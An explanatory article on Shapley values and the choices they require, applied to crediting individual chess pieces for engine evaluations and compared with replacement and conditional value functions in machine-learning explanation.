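# Shapley values for board positions: why pieces that depend on each other are hard to credit separately

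## What is a Shapley value, and what must be chosen before one can be computed?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the members of a group who produced it together. It gives each member an average of what that member adds to every possible group of the others. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. It comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what people can gain by acting together. Economists have used it to divide costs and profits. Since the early 2000s, machine-learning researchers have also used it to explain what a model computes, by treating the model's input features as the members of the group and its output as the total.

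Programs for chess and for Go, in which Black and White place stones on a grid to surround territory, can score a position. The score alone doesn't show which pieces are responsible for it. Shapley values can assign each piece a share, but how to divide the score is partly a matter of convention because pieces depend on each other. A bishop may matter only because it protects a queen, and the queen's attack may fail while a certain knight stands in the way. Anyone computing Shapley values must therefore make several choices first.

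### Players, coalitions and the formula

Game theorists call each item that shares the credit a player. On a chessboard the players are usually the pieces, so it helps to call the people or programs who move them White, Black or the engine. A coalition is any subset of the players, from the empty set to the full set N. The characteristic function v gives every coalition S a number v(S). Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described v(S) as what a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. In one of his examples, some traders own a left glove and others a right glove. A matched pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless, so v(S) is the number of pairs the traders in S can put together.

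Player i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in v when i joins. A trader with a right glove adds a dollar to a coalition that has an unpaired left glove and nothing to any other. Because the contribution depends on who is already in the coalition, Shapley took an average. A player's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution when players join one at a time and all orders are equally likely. With one left glove and two right gloves, the left glove's owner has a Shapley value of 2/3 of a dollar and each right glove's owner has 1/6.

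Many orders put the same set of players ahead of i, and grouping them gives the usual formula for n players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here |S| is the number of players in S. They can arrive in |S|! orders before i, the remaining players can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders after i, and there are n! orders in total. The fraction is therefore the probability that exactly the players in S arrive before i. The full calculation needs a value of v for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions. A chess game begins with 30 pieces besides the kings, so there are more than a billion coalitions.

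The argument for using this average over others is that only it satisfies four axioms. Efficiency means that the values of all the players add up to v(N). Symmetry means that two players get the same value if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them. The null player axiom gives zero to a player whose marginal contribution is always zero. Additivity means that a player's value under the sum of two characteristic functions is the sum of its values under each.

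Some authors list three axioms because Shapley's original efficiency axiom also covered null players (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*). Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, follow the standard theory and set the value of the empty coalition, v(∅), to zero. If v(∅) is not zero, the Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(∅).

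In *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, Neyman (1989) showed that the theorem holds even if the axioms are applied only to v, the subgames that come from restricting v to fewer players, and the sums and differences of these. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on applying the axioms to every possible game, most of which have nothing to do with the position on the board.

### A queen, a bishop and a knight

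White has a queen on d3 and a bishop on c2, one behind the other on the diagonal that ends at h7. Black has a king on g8, a rook on f8, pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and a knight on f6. White's king is out of the way, and White is to move. If the queen takes the pawn on h7, Black's king is in check. The king cannot take the queen, because the bishop protects it, and cannot move away, because the rook occupies f8 and the queen covers h8. The knight on f6 prevents mate because it can capture the queen.

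Suppose the players are the queen, the bishop and the knight, and everything else stays on the board. Let v(S) be 1 if White can mate at once on h7 when only the players in S are present, and 0 otherwise. Without the bishop, the king takes the queen. Without the queen, the bishop can give check on h7 but not mate. With the knight present, there is no mate. So {queen, bishop} is the only one of the eight coalitions worth 1. These values are illustrative and did not come from an engine.

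| Order of joining | Queen adds | Bishop adds | Knight adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| queen, bishop, knight | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| bishop, queen, knight | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| queen, knight, bishop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| knight, queen, bishop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bishop, knight, queen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| knight, bishop, queen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/3 |

The three values add up to 0, as efficiency requires, because White has no mate in the full position. The knight's value is negative because v measures White's prospects and the knight reduces them. Removing the knight from the full position raises v from 0 to 1, but the knight's value is smaller in magnitude than 1 because it is an average over all six orders. In four of those orders, the knight arrives before the queen and bishop are both present, so it has no mate to prevent and contributes 0.

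### How the value divides a joint effect

Neither the queen nor the bishop is worth anything alone in this example. Everything happens between pieces, and game theorists have a way to write that down. The interaction of a set S, also called its Harsanyi dividend after the economist John Harsanyi, is the part of v that appears only when every member of S is present, once the effects of all the smaller subsets are out of the way. An alternating sum does the subtraction:

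$$I(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L)$$

The interaction of the queen and bishop is v(queen, bishop) − v(queen) − v(bishop) + v(∅), or 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The interaction of all three pieces is v of the full set, minus v of each pair, plus v of each single piece, minus v of the empty set. Only v(queen, bishop) is nonzero, so the result is 0 − 1 = −1. Every other interaction is 0. The queen and bishop create a mate together, and adding the knight cancels it. The interactions of all the subsets of a coalition sum to its v, which for the full set is 1 − 1 = 0.

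The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its members. To see why, go back to the players arriving in random order. A marginal contribution is the sum of the interactions that the new arrival completes, an identity that lecture slides from Leipzig University write out in terms of Harsanyi dividends. The interaction of a set with k members therefore goes, in any given order, to whichever member arrives last. Each of the k is equally likely to be that one, and on average each receives a k-th part:

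$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

The queen and the bishop each get half of the +1 and a third of the −1, which comes to 1/6. The knight gets a third of the −1, which is −1/3. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) proves the equal split for a wider family of interactions that includes this one.

The same decomposition yields the uniqueness theorem. Any v with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of simple games, each with value c when all members of a set T are present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T never change the value of such a game, so they get zero by the null player axiom. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares by symmetry, and the shares add up to c by efficiency. By additivity, a player's Shapley value in v is the sum of its shares in the simple games, so the axioms determine it uniquely. *Unifying Attribution-Based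 Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) uses this argument, with the slightly stronger axiom of linearity in place of additivity.

The Shapley value gives the queen and bishop equal shares of the credit for the mate, because their joint effect requires both pieces and no other difference between them matters under the symmetry axiom. Many chess players would instead credit the queen and regard the bishop as support.

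### What an engine supplies

Whether White can mate at once is too coarse a measure for most positions, so researchers who want a finer one use a chess engine, a program that searches possible continuations and evaluates the positions it reaches. Its evaluation is a single number, traditionally in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), with a plus sign when White is ahead. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) describes +200 as an advantage of roughly two extra pawns.

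That description is now less exact. Programmers used to write the evaluation rules by hand and base them mainly on material. Stockfish, a free engine and one of the strongest, dropped its handwritten evaluation in version 16, released in June 2023, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. It now relies on a small, fast neural network of a type called NNUE, and on the fastest hardware Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second. Because the network's evaluation follows material much less closely, the Stockfish developers have tied the unit to results. A score of +1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.0 means an almost certain draw.

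A value network is a neural network that estimates the chance of winning from a position without searching ahead. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which beat Stockfish in the late 2010s, used this kind of learned evaluation instead of handwritten rules, and strong Go programs have value networks too. The two sources of v can give different values for the same board. A search may find a mate several moves deep that a value network will miss unless it has learned to recognise the pattern in training.

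### What the theorem leaves open

The uniqueness theorem guarantees a single set of Shapley values for a position only once v is given, and an engine or network does not by itself determine v. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) breaks explanations of this type into three independent choices: how to remove features, what aspect of the model's behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the effects. The Shapley formula settles only the last. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare several ways of making the other choices and conclude that the results differ so much as to render "the uniqueness result meaningless". This is slightly overstated, since the theorem still rules out every other way of averaging the same v, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer one v over another.

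The first choice is which pieces count as players. In the example, the black rook was part of the fixed background. If it is made a fourth player, the mate on h7 requires the rook as well, because without it the king escapes to f8. There is now an interaction of +1 among queen, bishop and rook and one of −1 among all four pieces. The queen, the bishop and the rook get 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 each, and the knight gets −1/4. The queen's value has halved although the position is the same, and the black rook counts in White's favour because it blocks its own king's escape.

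Kumar and colleagues describe a similar effect in ordinary data. If a model has two features, A and B, the value of A is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds after B. Adding an exact copy of B as a third player changes the weights from 1/2 each to 1/3 and 2/3, although the model's predictions on the data stay the same. Zheng and colleagues point out that no theory determines whether the players in a text should be words or fragments of words. On a board, treating several pieces as a single player also changes the values.

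Someone must then define v(S) when some of the players are missing. Shapley defined it as what a coalition can secure against the other players, but this does not carry over, since a missing knight does not play against the queen and bishop. A program that takes a whole position as its input has no built-in way to evaluate part of one. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes this difficulty for models of every kind. One can take the piece off the board, as in the example, or fill the gap from other data in one of several ways. The uniqueness theorem in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) explicitly takes this choice as given, in the form of a function that specifies what the input becomes when features are absent.

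The scale of the output is easier to overlook. Centipawn scores have no upper limit, and engines often represent a forced mate by an arbitrary large constant, so a few coalitions with a mate in them could swamp the average. For this reason Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (SHAP is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values for a model's input features), converts a score of s centipawns into a probability that White wins:

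$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s}}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.00368$$

A level position has p = 0.5. According to Stockfish, a level score means a near-certain draw, so p is easier to read as an expected result, with a draw counting as half a win, than as the chance of winning.

Converting centipawns to probabilities never changes which of two positions is better for White, but it can reverse the sign of a Shapley value. In an example with invented scores, the players are a white queen and a white knight. The evaluation is 0 with neither on the board, −100 with only the knight (because it gets in the way of White's other pieces), +900 with only the queen, and +1200 with both. The knight contributes −100 when added first and +300 when added after the queen, so its Shapley value is the average, +100 centipawns. In probabilities, the knight takes White from 0.500 to 0.409 when added first and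 from 0.965 to 0.988 when added after the queen, so its Shapley value is about −0.03. White is already winning with the queen alone, so the extra 300 centipawns raise the probability by only 0.023.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found reversals of this kind in a simple model, a regression that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. They computed Shapley values for its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a yes), its probability and its final decision. The sign of a feature's Shapley value and the feature that mattered most could both change depending on which of the three they used. The chess case is closely parallel, because under Spinnato's formula the centipawn score is a fixed multiple of the log-odds, and the mate-or-no-mate function in the example is a yes-or-no decision. However, Kumar and Chandran average out missing features instead of removing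 them, so their results can differ for an additional reason. Learning a feature's value reduces uncertainty, which can raise the expected probability even when the expected log-odds stay the same.

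## How have Shapley values been computed for chess pieces?

Francesco Spinnato of the University of Pisa, whose work supplied the probability formula above, made the most direct attempt. He presented it in October 2025 at a workshop in Bologna on artificial intelligence and human game-playing. Other researchers had already divided Stockfish's evaluation among broad concepts such as king safety. Spinnato divided it among the individual pieces, so he had to make every choice that the uniqueness theorem leaves open.

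### From a position to a list of values

Every piece except the two kings is a player. The kings stay on the board in every coalition because an engine cannot evaluate a position without them. To find v(S), the program removes all the other pieces outside S and leaves everything else unchanged, including whose turn it is and who may still castle. Stockfish 17.1 then evaluates the reduced position, and the logistic curve converts its centipawn score into a probability that White wins. If a reduced position breaks the rules of chess, the program gives the move to the other side. If the position is still illegal, the program uses 0.5 as the probability.

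The curve comes from the chess site Lichess, which gives its constant as 0.00368208 and bases it on the results of games between players rated 2300. It converts a score of +300 centipawns to a probability of about 0.75. Lichess uses the curve to make evaluations easier to interpret, while Spinnato uses it mainly to keep forced mates from dominating the average.

With only the kings on the board the game is a draw, so v(∅) is 0.5, and the values of the pieces add up to the probability for the full position minus 0.5. In most applications of SHAP, researchers have to estimate the starting value, v(∅), by averaging the model's output over a dataset. Here it is the evaluation of one known position, although in Spinnato's charts it still has the usual SHAP label, E[f(X)], which denotes an average.

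He computes the averages with a sampling program from the SHAP software. It adds pieces in random orders, compares the evaluation before and after each piece is added, and averages the differences for each piece. Stockfish has 5 seconds to evaluate the original position and 0.1 seconds for each reduced one, and the program evaluates at most 10,000 reduced positions per board.

### Two rooks against a queen

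Spinnato prints the evaluation of every coalition for one small position, so readers can check the calculation by hand. White has a king on f3 and rooks on e3 and e4. Black has a king on c7 and a queen on c6. It is White's move.

| Pieces present besides the kings | Probability that White wins |
|---|---|
| none | 0.500 |
| queen | 0.017 |
| rook e3 | 0.980 |
| rook e4 | 0.983 |
| queen, rook e3 | 0.283 |
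| queen, rook e4 | 0.277 |
| both rooks | 0.997 |
| all three | 0.500 |

The queen changes the probability by −0.483 if it joins first and by −0.497 if it joins last, each of which happens in a third of the orders. In the remaining third it joins second, and the change is −0.697 after the rook on e3 or −0.706 after the rook on e4. The average over all orders is −0.56. The same calculation gives each rook +0.28, so the three values add up to 0, as they should in a position that the engine evaluates as level.

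The values Spinnato reports match a scale from 0 to 1, so a value of 0.28 means 28 percentage points of winning probability. His caption describes the evaluations as "% white to win - % black to win", where the hyphen separates a pair of figures, such as 27.7% for White and 72.3% for Black. If it were a minus sign, the scale would run from −1 to 1 and all the values would double, to −1.12 for the queen and +0.56 for each rook.

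The table also shows how a piece's Shapley value differs from its leave-one-out value, the change when only that piece is removed from the full position. Removing the rook on e3 lowers White's probability from 0.500 to 0.277, so its leave-one-out value is 22 points, while its Shapley value is 28 points. Spinnato warns against confusing the two.

### What the examples show

Most of Spinnato's evidence is a series of positions, each chosen to illustrate a theme that chess players would recognise.

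In one of them, White is losing badly, with a winning probability of 0.031. White's pawn on f4 stands between the white rook on f3 and the black king on f7. Its value is −0.16, so White's only pawn helps Black more than any of Black's own four pawns does. Without it, the rook would be giving check, and with the move passed to Black, the position would be checkmate. Removing the pawn from the full position therefore changes the winning probability by much more than 0.16. The pawn's Shapley value is smaller because the mate also needs White's queen and rook and the four black pawns that block their own king's escape, and the f4 pawn is added after all six in only one order out of seven. This is probably the best of the examples, because counting material would never show that a pawn was harming its own side.

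A rook ending shows that mobility also affects a piece's value. Each side has a rook and four pawns, but White's probability of winning is 0.975. The white rook on b2 moves freely and has a value of 0.56. The black rook on b5, hemmed in by pawns, contributes only 0.32 in Black's favour. The difference between the rooks accounts for about half of White's advantage over a level game.

The values are harder to interpret when a piece is pinned, meaning that it cannot move without exposing something more valuable behind it. In one position, Black has a king on a8, a rook on a7 and a queen on b7, and White's bishop on f3 pins the queen to the king along the diagonal. The queen's value is −0.23, smaller in magnitude than the rook's −0.27, although a queen is normally worth almost twice as much as a rook. The bishop gets +0.41. Spinnato suggests that these numbers could lead a novice to notice the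 pin. They might, but the novice would still have to study the board to find out why the queen's value is low.

White's queen, on c7, is also pinned, and its value of +0.58 is not far above the bishop's. Spinnato concludes from this that White should probably move the bishop or the king. The best move is king to h8. However, the king has no Shapley value, so this advice comes from understanding the pins and not from the numbers.

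#### Bishop against knight

Two endgames test whether the method distinguishes a good bishop from a bad one. In the first, White has a bishop, Black has a knight, and each side has four pawns. The bishop can switch quickly from one side of the board to the other until the knight fails to keep up and Black loses a pawn. White's winning probability is 0.811, and the bishop's value is +0.36, against −0.26 for the knight. The second endgame comes from a rapid game between Melkumyan and Gabuzyan in Yerevan in 2016. White's own pawns restrict the bishop, and Black's knight is well placed in the centre. White's winning probability is 0.113, and the knight has the larger absolute value, at −0.40 against +0.27 for the bishop.

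Spinnato takes this as confirmation that the method identifies the better piece. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because in both positions the better piece belongs to the winning side. Under the efficiency axiom, the values of all the pieces must add up to the advantage, so the winning side's pieces must have more value in total. With equal material, its bishop or knight would tend to get the higher value even if that piece were not especially good.

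The pawns' values support this reading. In the first endgame, White's four pawns have a total value of 0.65 and Black's four have 0.43. The pawns account for about 0.22 of White's advantage of 0.31, and the difference between bishop and knight accounts for only 0.10. In the second endgame, each side has three pawns, and roughly two-thirds of the winning side's advantage comes from the pawns. Some of the pawns' contribution may be due to the bishop or knight, since the Shapley value splits a joint effect among the pieces involved. A more demanding test would use a position in which the side with the better minor piece is losing for some other reason.

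#### A knight that seems to do nothing

In another example, White can force mate in two moves. White has a king on e8, a queen on e1, a rook on c7, a knight on a7 and a pawn on b7, against a king on b8 and a rook on a8. The knight's value is only +0.02. In his blog post about the work, Spinnato suggests that the knight is therefore probably not the piece to move, and he is correct, because the solution starts with the queen moving to b4. If Black's rook then takes the knight, White's rook mates on c8.

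But the knight on a7 is needed for mate if Black's king takes the white rook on c7 instead. White's pawn then captures on a8, becomes a second knight and gives mate, while the knight on a7 guards c6 and c8. The Shapley value of the knight on a7 is close to zero because White's other pieces are usually enough to win without it, even if the win takes longer. The value measures how much the knight changes the probability of winning, whereas someone solving the puzzle wants to know whether it takes part in the quickest mate.

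#### Stockfish and Leela

Spinnato also compares two engines on a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. One is Stockfish, and the other is Leela, an engine built on the same principles as AlphaZero. Both prefer White, but Stockfish gives a probability of 0.906 and Leela 0.671. The piece-by-piece values are closer than those totals suggest:

| Piece | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
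| White queen, f4 | +0.58 | +0.56 |
| White rook, f6 | +0.41 | +0.35 |
| Black queen, h8 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Black rook, e7 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Black rook, f8 | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| White bishop, b3 | +0.19 | +0.19 |

Spinnato highlights the white rook on f6 and the black queen on h8. Stockfish rates the rook well above the queen, while Leela rates them about equally. The engines differ by 0.06 on the rook and 0.05 on the queen, which together explain less than half of the 0.235 gap between the engines. The rest comes from small differences across the other pieces.

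Lichess derived its curve from Stockfish's centipawns, which may not be equivalent to another engine's. Spinnato describes no other conversion. If he used the same curve for Leela, some of the apparent difference in piece values may only reflect how the two engines scale their scores.

### How much computing it takes

Every extra piece doubles the number of coalitions. At Spinnato's rate of 0.1 seconds for each reduced position, evaluating all of them one after another would take:

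| Non-king pieces | Coalitions | Time for all of them | Largest share that 10,000 evaluations can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.7 minutes | 100% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 27 minutes | 61% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 1.8 hours | 15% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 29 hours | 1% |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 3.4 years | 0.001% |

A complete calculation for the opening position, with all 30 pieces, is therefore infeasible on one computer. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces, which he says takes around 5 minutes on a laptop with an Apple M1 Pro processor. This is faster than expected from the table, since even 10,000 evaluations of 0.1 seconds each would take almost 17 minutes in sequence. The program presumably ran several evaluations at once, reused earlier results or stopped some searches early.

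Nearly all of his examples are well under the limit, and six of the eight thematic positions have ten or fewer non-king pieces. The position used to compare Stockfish with Leela has 16, which exceeds the limit. No example comes from an opening or a crowded middlegame, where players might most want help understanding an evaluation.

Sampling can make Shapley values practical to estimate even when there are too many coalitions to evaluate them all. The accuracy of a sampled average depends on how many marginal contributions the program draws and how much they vary, not directly on the fraction of coalitions sampled. If a piece's contributions have a standard deviation of σ, the average of m independent draws has a standard error of σ/√m. If σ is 0.3, for example, reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes 225 draws per piece. Each draw needs two evaluations, one with the piece and one without,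 so 30 pieces need 13,500 evaluations, or about 22 minutes at 0.1 seconds each.

That figure for σ is only an illustration. A piece that matters in a few rare coalitions might need many more draws, and sampling can miss those coalitions, as Spinnato notes. Still, a rough estimate for a full board looks feasible, though an exact answer does not.

The same formula gives reason for caution about small differences. With 16 pieces and 10,000 evaluations, each piece gets about 312 draws. If σ is again 0.3, the standard error is 0.017 for each value and about 0.024 for a difference between two engines. The differences of 0.06 for the rook and 0.05 for the queen would then be only about 2.5 and 2 times the standard error. Spinnato gives no margins of error, so readers cannot tell whether a second run would produce the same ranking.

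He proposes two ways to save time. One is to remove groups of pieces together, which reduces the number of players but also changes the values. The other is to use chess knowledge to choose the samples instead of drawing them uniformly.

### The case for the method

Spinnato justifies removing pieces at random, which no chess move does, by pointing out that chess teachers have long done something similar. José Raúl Capablanca, world champion in the 1920s, recommended simplifying a position to bring out lasting features such as an extra pawn on one side of the board. Later authors, including Mark Dvoretsky, encouraged players to imagine a piece gone and ask whether the position would improve. Spinnato wants to answer that question with numbers. He hopes these will help commentators explain a sudden swing in an engine's evaluation and help composers judge how much each piece contributes to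 a puzzle.

Chess teaching gives some support for valuing a piece by removing it. A player who imagines the f4 pawn gone, with everything else in place, is working out a leave-one-out value. Players don't imagine thousands of boards with random sets of pieces missing and average the results, as one would to estimate a Shapley value. The analogy makes removing pieces seem more natural, but it gives no reason to prefer the Shapley value to the simpler leave-one-out value.

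Spinnato acknowledges that the values don't show the king's importance. In a position from a 2015 game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, White's best move is a quiet king move to g1, but the chart of values can't show anything about the king. He also notes that many of the reduced positions could never arise in a game, and that a high value doesn't mean a player should move the piece, nor does a low value mean the player should give it up. He recommends treating the results as teaching aids that show how an engine evaluates the pieces.

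### What evidence is missing

It is still unknown whether they work as teaching aids. Spinnato did not test the method with learners, and he says a controlled study remains to be done. He chose the positions himself, mostly to illustrate ideas a strong player could already explain. He also reports no systematic comparison with known answers, such as a large set of pinned and unpinned pieces in otherwise similar positions.

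Chess would suit such a comparison. Mücke and Pfahler (2022), in *Check Mate*, proposed using the game to test explanation methods because most real-world data have no correct explanation to compare with, so researchers often have to rely on anecdotes or on whether an explanation looks plausible. In chess, a program can identify every pin with certainty. A test could check whether Shapley values fall when a piece becomes pinned, and how often they fall just as much for other reasons.

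Recent work has moved away from the full calculation. Tang and colleagues, writing in April 2026, say they adopt Spinnato's definition of a piece's contribution, but they compute the leave-one-out value, which is the change in evaluation when only that piece is removed. This takes one evaluation for each piece and one for the full position, so a board with 30 non-king pieces needs 31 evaluations instead of about a billion. This let them collect more than 12 million values from grandmaster games and train a neural network to predict them, with an average error of about 65 centipawns on games not used in training. They acknowledge that removing one piece at a time ignores interactions between pieces, which are the reason for using Shapley values.

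Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, cite Spinnato but explain why an engine prefers one move to another. Their work is useful here because they tested their explanations on new positions. They asked language models to state a property that is true after the better move and false after the worse one, then checked each property on 24 positions the model had not seen. Eight of these followed the better move, eight followed the worse one, and eight came from lines that began with the better move but later lost the advantage. The score was the lowest accuracy among the three groups.

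Explanations that fitted the original examples often failed this test. One model's property was that White had a queen on d1 and Black had one on a5. This separated the positions the model had seen, but it was also true in all eight lines that lost the advantage, so it scored zero. Across the eight models tested, average scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.17 with direct prompting and only from 0.17 to 0.30 with the researchers' own method. Spinnato's values are not properties of this kind and might do better on a suitable test, but an explanation that fits a few selected boards can still be wrong about others.

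Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled players to choose between pairs of explanations. The players preferred the one with the higher score in 61% of 232 choices (95% confidence interval: 50% to 72%). When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time. Expert approval is therefore a noisy measure. A study of Shapley values would need many positions and judges, or a more objective outcome, such as whether learners who see the values then choose better moves.

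## What can it mean for a piece to be absent?

Spinnato's program treats a missing piece as one that has been removed from the board. That seems the obvious choice for chess, but most models have no equivalent of an empty square. A model that predicts income from age and education needs an age for everyone. Researchers who explain such models have had to define v(S) in other ways, each of which gives a different meaning to a piece's absence.

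In the earlier position, White's queen and bishop would mate on h7 if Black had no knight on f6. Suppose White's chance of winning is 0.5 with the knight there and 1 without it. What is v for the coalition of every piece except the knight?

If the program takes the knight off the board, White mates and v is 1.

The program could instead fill f6 with whatever stands there in a position drawn at random from a collection of games. If f6 is empty in 70% of those positions and holds a black knight in the other 30%, v is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

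Another option is to treat the contents of f6 as unknown and average over positions that match this one on every other square. Most of these positions would probably have the knight on f6, because players usually trade pieces about evenly and Black would be well behind in material without it. If 90% of them do, v is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

The knight could also stay on the board but be hidden from White's program. If the program guesses from the other squares, it takes on h7 about 10% of the time. The knight then captures the queen and White loses, so v is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45.

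| What absence means | v without the knight | Change when the knight joins last | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The piece leaves the board | 1.00 | −0.50 | How would White stand if Black didn't have this knight? |
| Another position supplies the contents of f6 | 0.85 | −0.35 | How does the evaluation respond when the actual contents of f6 take the place of typical ones? |
| The contents of f6 are unknown | 0.55 | −0.05 | What does f6 reveal that the rest of the board does not? |
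| White's program can't see f6 | 0.45 | +0.05 | How much does seeing f6 help White choose a move? |

The numbers are invented, but the change of sign in the last row could really happen. The knight is bad for White, but White benefits from seeing it because that prevents a blunder. Two explanations could give the same piece values of −0.50 and +0.05 and both be correct.

### The replacement and conditional value functions

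Let f be the model, x the position to explain, and S̄ the features outside S. A feature is one item of the model's input, such as the contents of a square. The replacement value function keeps the features in S and takes the others from a random position X′, without regard to the features it has kept:

$$v_{\text{rep}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The conditional value function averages over positions X that agree with x on the features in S, weighted by how likely they are:

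$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

If the features are independent, the two functions are equal. In most data the features are not independent, and real inputs occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Researchers call that part the data manifold, so they often call the replacement function "off-manifold" and the conditional function "on-manifold".

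*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) also defines a simpler kind of replacement, in which the new values all come from one fixed input, the baseline. Taking pieces off a chessboard fits this definition, with the squares as the features and a board with only the two kings as the baseline. A square that is already empty is the same in the position and the baseline, so it is a null player and gets zero. Chess is unusual in having a meaningful baseline, because an empty square is a normal part of the game, whereas an age of zero or a black pixel is an arbitrary stand-in for missing data.

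*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses an example to show how much the replacement and conditional functions can differ. A self-driving car passes two junctions, each with a sign. The first sign has a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the second has a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles. The car follows the arrows and ignores the distances. The quantity to explain is the probability that the car turns right at the first junction, which is 1 when it can read the whole sign. The average probability of turning right over the two junctions is 0.5.

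When only the distance is known, the replacement function combines "10 miles" with an arrow from either sign, so the probability stays at 0.5. The arrow gets the full 0.5 and the distance gets 0. The conditional function uses the fact that "10 miles" appears only with the right-hand arrow, so knowing the distance is as informative as knowing the arrow, and each gets 0.25.

### The dispute between them

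Sundararajan and Najmi, and separately Janzing and colleagues in 2020, defended replacement by arguing that a feature the model never uses should get zero credit. Beechey and colleagues explain that the replacement function guarantees this, but the conditional function does not. The car would drive exactly the same way if someone painted over all the distances, yet the conditional function gives the distance half the credit.

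The drawback of that guarantee is that the model must be run on inputs that never occur. Replacement produces a sign with a right-hand arrow and a distance of 2 miles, and no such sign exists. The car's rule is simple enough to give a sensible answer anyway. A neural network may not, because its training did not constrain its output on such inputs.

A stronger objection, from Frye and colleagues, is that the replacement function can give different explanations for two models that differ only on impossible inputs. They took a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data, but under the replacement function the Shapley value of sex fell to zero. The conditional function gave similar explanations for both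 networks. A company could retrain a biased model in this way to hide its bias from an auditor.

They also tested both functions on a problem with a known answer. They generated 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features each and made 1% of them outliers, in which the first five features broke a pattern that the other features followed. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest Shapley values. The replacement function failed for about a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise and for about two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional function made far fewer errors. The replacement function did badly because it splices data points together, and splicing two normal points often creates an outlier.

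This test favours the conditional function in two ways. Outliers here are defined as points that break the usual correlations, so a method that ignores correlations was likely to do poorly on them. Frye and colleagues also created the data themselves, so they knew its exact distribution, which anyone working with real data has to estimate.

Another of their experiments shows what the conditional function measures. They trained a model to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. They then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and calculated how much each feature improved accuracy on average. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original model. So for an accurate model, the conditional function shows which features carry information about the outcome. This is useful, but it is more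 about drug use than about how the model calculates its predictions.

This is why the sides still disagree. Yeh and colleagues note that some researchers see credit for an unused feature as a strength, because it can reveal that a model relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute, while others see it as a fault. The copied feature in the example from Kumar and colleagues gets its share of the credit this way. Under the replacement function, a copy that the model ignores would get none. Yeh and colleagues report that Kumar and colleagues see the lack of a good option as a serious problem for using Shapley values in general, while Chen and colleagues advise choosing according to the application.

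Yeh and colleagues are not satisfied with either function, and argue that conditional explanations, too, can be manipulated by someone who changes the model only where data are rare. They propose a third, the Joint Baseline value function, which takes into account both the model's output and how likely the input is, and they prove that it is the only function that satisfies their axioms. As with Shapley's theorem, anyone who rejects one of the axioms can reject the function. On a chessboard, the function would also require an estimate of how likely each reduced position is, and removal was attractive partly because it needs no such estimate.

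The choice of function depends on what someone explaining a board position wants to know. Crediting a piece that the engine ignores is wrong if they want to know how the engine's calculation responds to the piece, but appropriate if they want to know what a commentator could infer from seeing it. Neither function measures what would happen if the piece were gone.

### Replacement on a board

Splicing positions together breaks the rules of chess in ways that depend on the choice of features. Suppose each feature is the location of one piece. If the program takes the white queen's location from another game, the queen may land on a square that a knight already occupies. If White had lost the queen in that game, the program has to take it off the board, so replacing the feature means removing the piece.

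When the features are squares, two pieces can't share a square, but the board can end up with the wrong number of pieces. In the position with the mate on h7, f6 might be filled with a black king, which would give Black two kings, or with a white knight, which would put Black's king in check on White's turn.

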